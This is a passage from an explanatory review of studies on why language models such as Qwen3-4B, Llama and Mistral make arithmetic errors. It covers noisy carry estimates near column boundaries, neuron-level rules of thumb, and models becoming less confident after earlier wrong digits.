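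Differences between runs could also explain these rates, without any propagation. Suppose that errors are independent within each run, but 22% of runs have an error rate of 11.4% per step and the rest have a rate of 1%. An error then probably comes from one of the high-error runs, and the error rate is 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error, the same as reported (own calculation). Inserting the first error, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total, avoids this ambiguity.

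### Errors near carry boundaries

Some researchers have studied which additions fail and what happens inside the network when they do. In *The Shape of Addition* (June 2026), Wen and colleagues stopped each of Qwen3-4B's 10,000 three-number additions at its first wrong digit, so none of the errors they studied resulted from an earlier mistake.

These errors clustered where the total carried into a column was close to a whole number. At one digit position examined more closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one. Wen and colleagues model the network as estimating the incoming total, Φ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, then rounding the estimate down to get the carry. They fitted σ = 0.05. With that much noise, the carry would be wrong 34% of the time for a total of 1.98, 2% of the time for 1.90, and almost never for 1.51 (own calculations).

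With random digits, about 4% of columns would get the wrong carry on average. The noise grows when there are more numbers to add. The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five, which would raise the average error rate to about 10% and 20% respectively (own calculations).

The fitted noise doesn't account for all the errors. With 4% of carries wrong, Qwen3-4B would get about two thirds of its sums entirely right (own calculation), but it got only 28% right. Wen and colleagues note that the first and last columns behave differently from the rest, and that some errors don't involve carries. The noise may also be larger in some columns than the single fitted value.

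They then used small classifiers, called probes, to estimate two quantities from the network's activity, one probe for the sum of the digits in the current column and one for the carry. Combining the two estimates gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum instead raised it only to 90.5%. The network therefore had a fairly reliable column sum even in many cases where it wrote the wrong digit, and the carry was less reliable.

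They also shifted the activity toward a higher or lower carry, and the digit changed accordingly. In four examples, the two errors lay close to a boundary and needed a smaller shift than the two correct answers. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network uses this activity to produce the digit.

These errors fit neither definition. They resemble bugs because the numbers partly predict which columns fail. The model also always chose its most probable token, so the same prompt would produce the same error again, and the input therefore determines what Wen and colleagues call noise. But no pair of digits or type of column always fails, and both main parts of the procedure are present. The model seems to have a workable method that isn't precise enough for totals near a boundary.

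A wrong procedure could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a model uses only the next two columns to the right to work out a carry. If these and the column after them add up to 19, 9 and 20, the full total is 1.9 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 2.01, but the model gets 1.99 and carries 1 instead of 2. Its errors would also cluster where the total is near a whole number, but every wrong carry would be too low. Wen and colleagues found errors in both directions, which counts against this procedure. A model that used a typical value for the columns it ignored could still err in both directions, so it would help to check whether changing distant digits affects the answer.

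### Many rules of thumb for one sum

The distinction between slips and bugs assumes that a model has something like a single procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four open-weight models, including Llama3-8B, answer short problems such as 226 − 68, and found no such procedure. Each number and answer was small enough to be a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer at once.

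Researchers replaced the activity of individual parts of the network with activity from a different problem to see which parts affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for most of its arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raised the probability of some answers, and the right answer usually received the largest total increase.

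Switching off the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems with that pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved most of the affected problems, because several other patterns also supported the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then asked why some answers were wrong. If a rule of thumb were missing, the failed problems should match fewer of these neurons. They compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that the failed problems matched more of the neurons on average, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. So they found no missing part of the kind that Brown and VanLehn found in schoolchildren. The weak push isn't random either, since the numbers in the prompt determine it. The comparison covered only 100 problems and the average difference was slight, so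 the weaker push may not explain most failures.

If the right answer and a wrong one receive nearly equal support, sampling will sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. The model will then fail consistently on some sums, vary on others and succeed consistently on the rest. Repeated runs often show this kind of mix. If a longer task requires many such sums with random numbers, the model is about equally likely to get each one wrong, so accuracy falls geometrically with the number of steps even if most of the errors are repeatable. The study covered only single sums, so it can't show whether this happens in long written calculations.

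### The last digit of a product

The last digit of 592 × 392 = 232064 comes from 2 × 2 = 4 alone. If the chance of an error depended only on the operation, a model would get the last digit right equally often however long the factors were.

In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found that Llama 2 and Mistral-7B were more confident in the correct last digit of a product when given the correct earlier digits. They ran each problem many times while randomly switching off small parts of the network, and measured the model's confidence in a digit as the share of runs that produced it. When Llama 2-13B wrote out the whole product, its average confidence in the correct last digit was 0.78 for two-digit factors and 0.13 for five-digit factors. Supplying the correct earlier digits raised its confidence for five-digit factors to 0.43, and Mistral-7B's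 from 0.22 to 0.55.

A model that lacked the rule for last digits wouldn't improve when given the other digits, so the result is evidence against a missing procedure. It is also evidence against independent slips, because the earlier digits would then make no difference. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model can distinguish correct from incorrect text, and that after a wrong beginning it tends to continue with more wrong digits. This is the same idea as self-conditioning in the running-total experiment.

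Much of the improvement might instead come from keeping the models from losing count of the digits. When the two Llama 2 models worked out 592 × 392 unaided, their most common output in the sixth position was a marker that ends the answer, which means they often wrote a product that was too short. Supplying the first five digits of the right answer removes earlier errors, but it also shows the model how far along it is. Confidence still fell with length when the earlier digits were correct, from 0.82 to 0.43 for Llama 2-13B, so earlier errors can't be the only problem.

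The published averages cover only ten problems for each pair of lengths and measure confidence, not accuracy. The random switching-off also adds variation that the model wouldn't have in normal use, so the spread between runs can't test for slips. To separate the two explanations, Gambardella and colleagues could supply the right number of earlier digits but with wrong values. If these helped as much as correct digits, the model's trouble would be with position. Otherwise, its own earlier mistakes would be the more likely cause.
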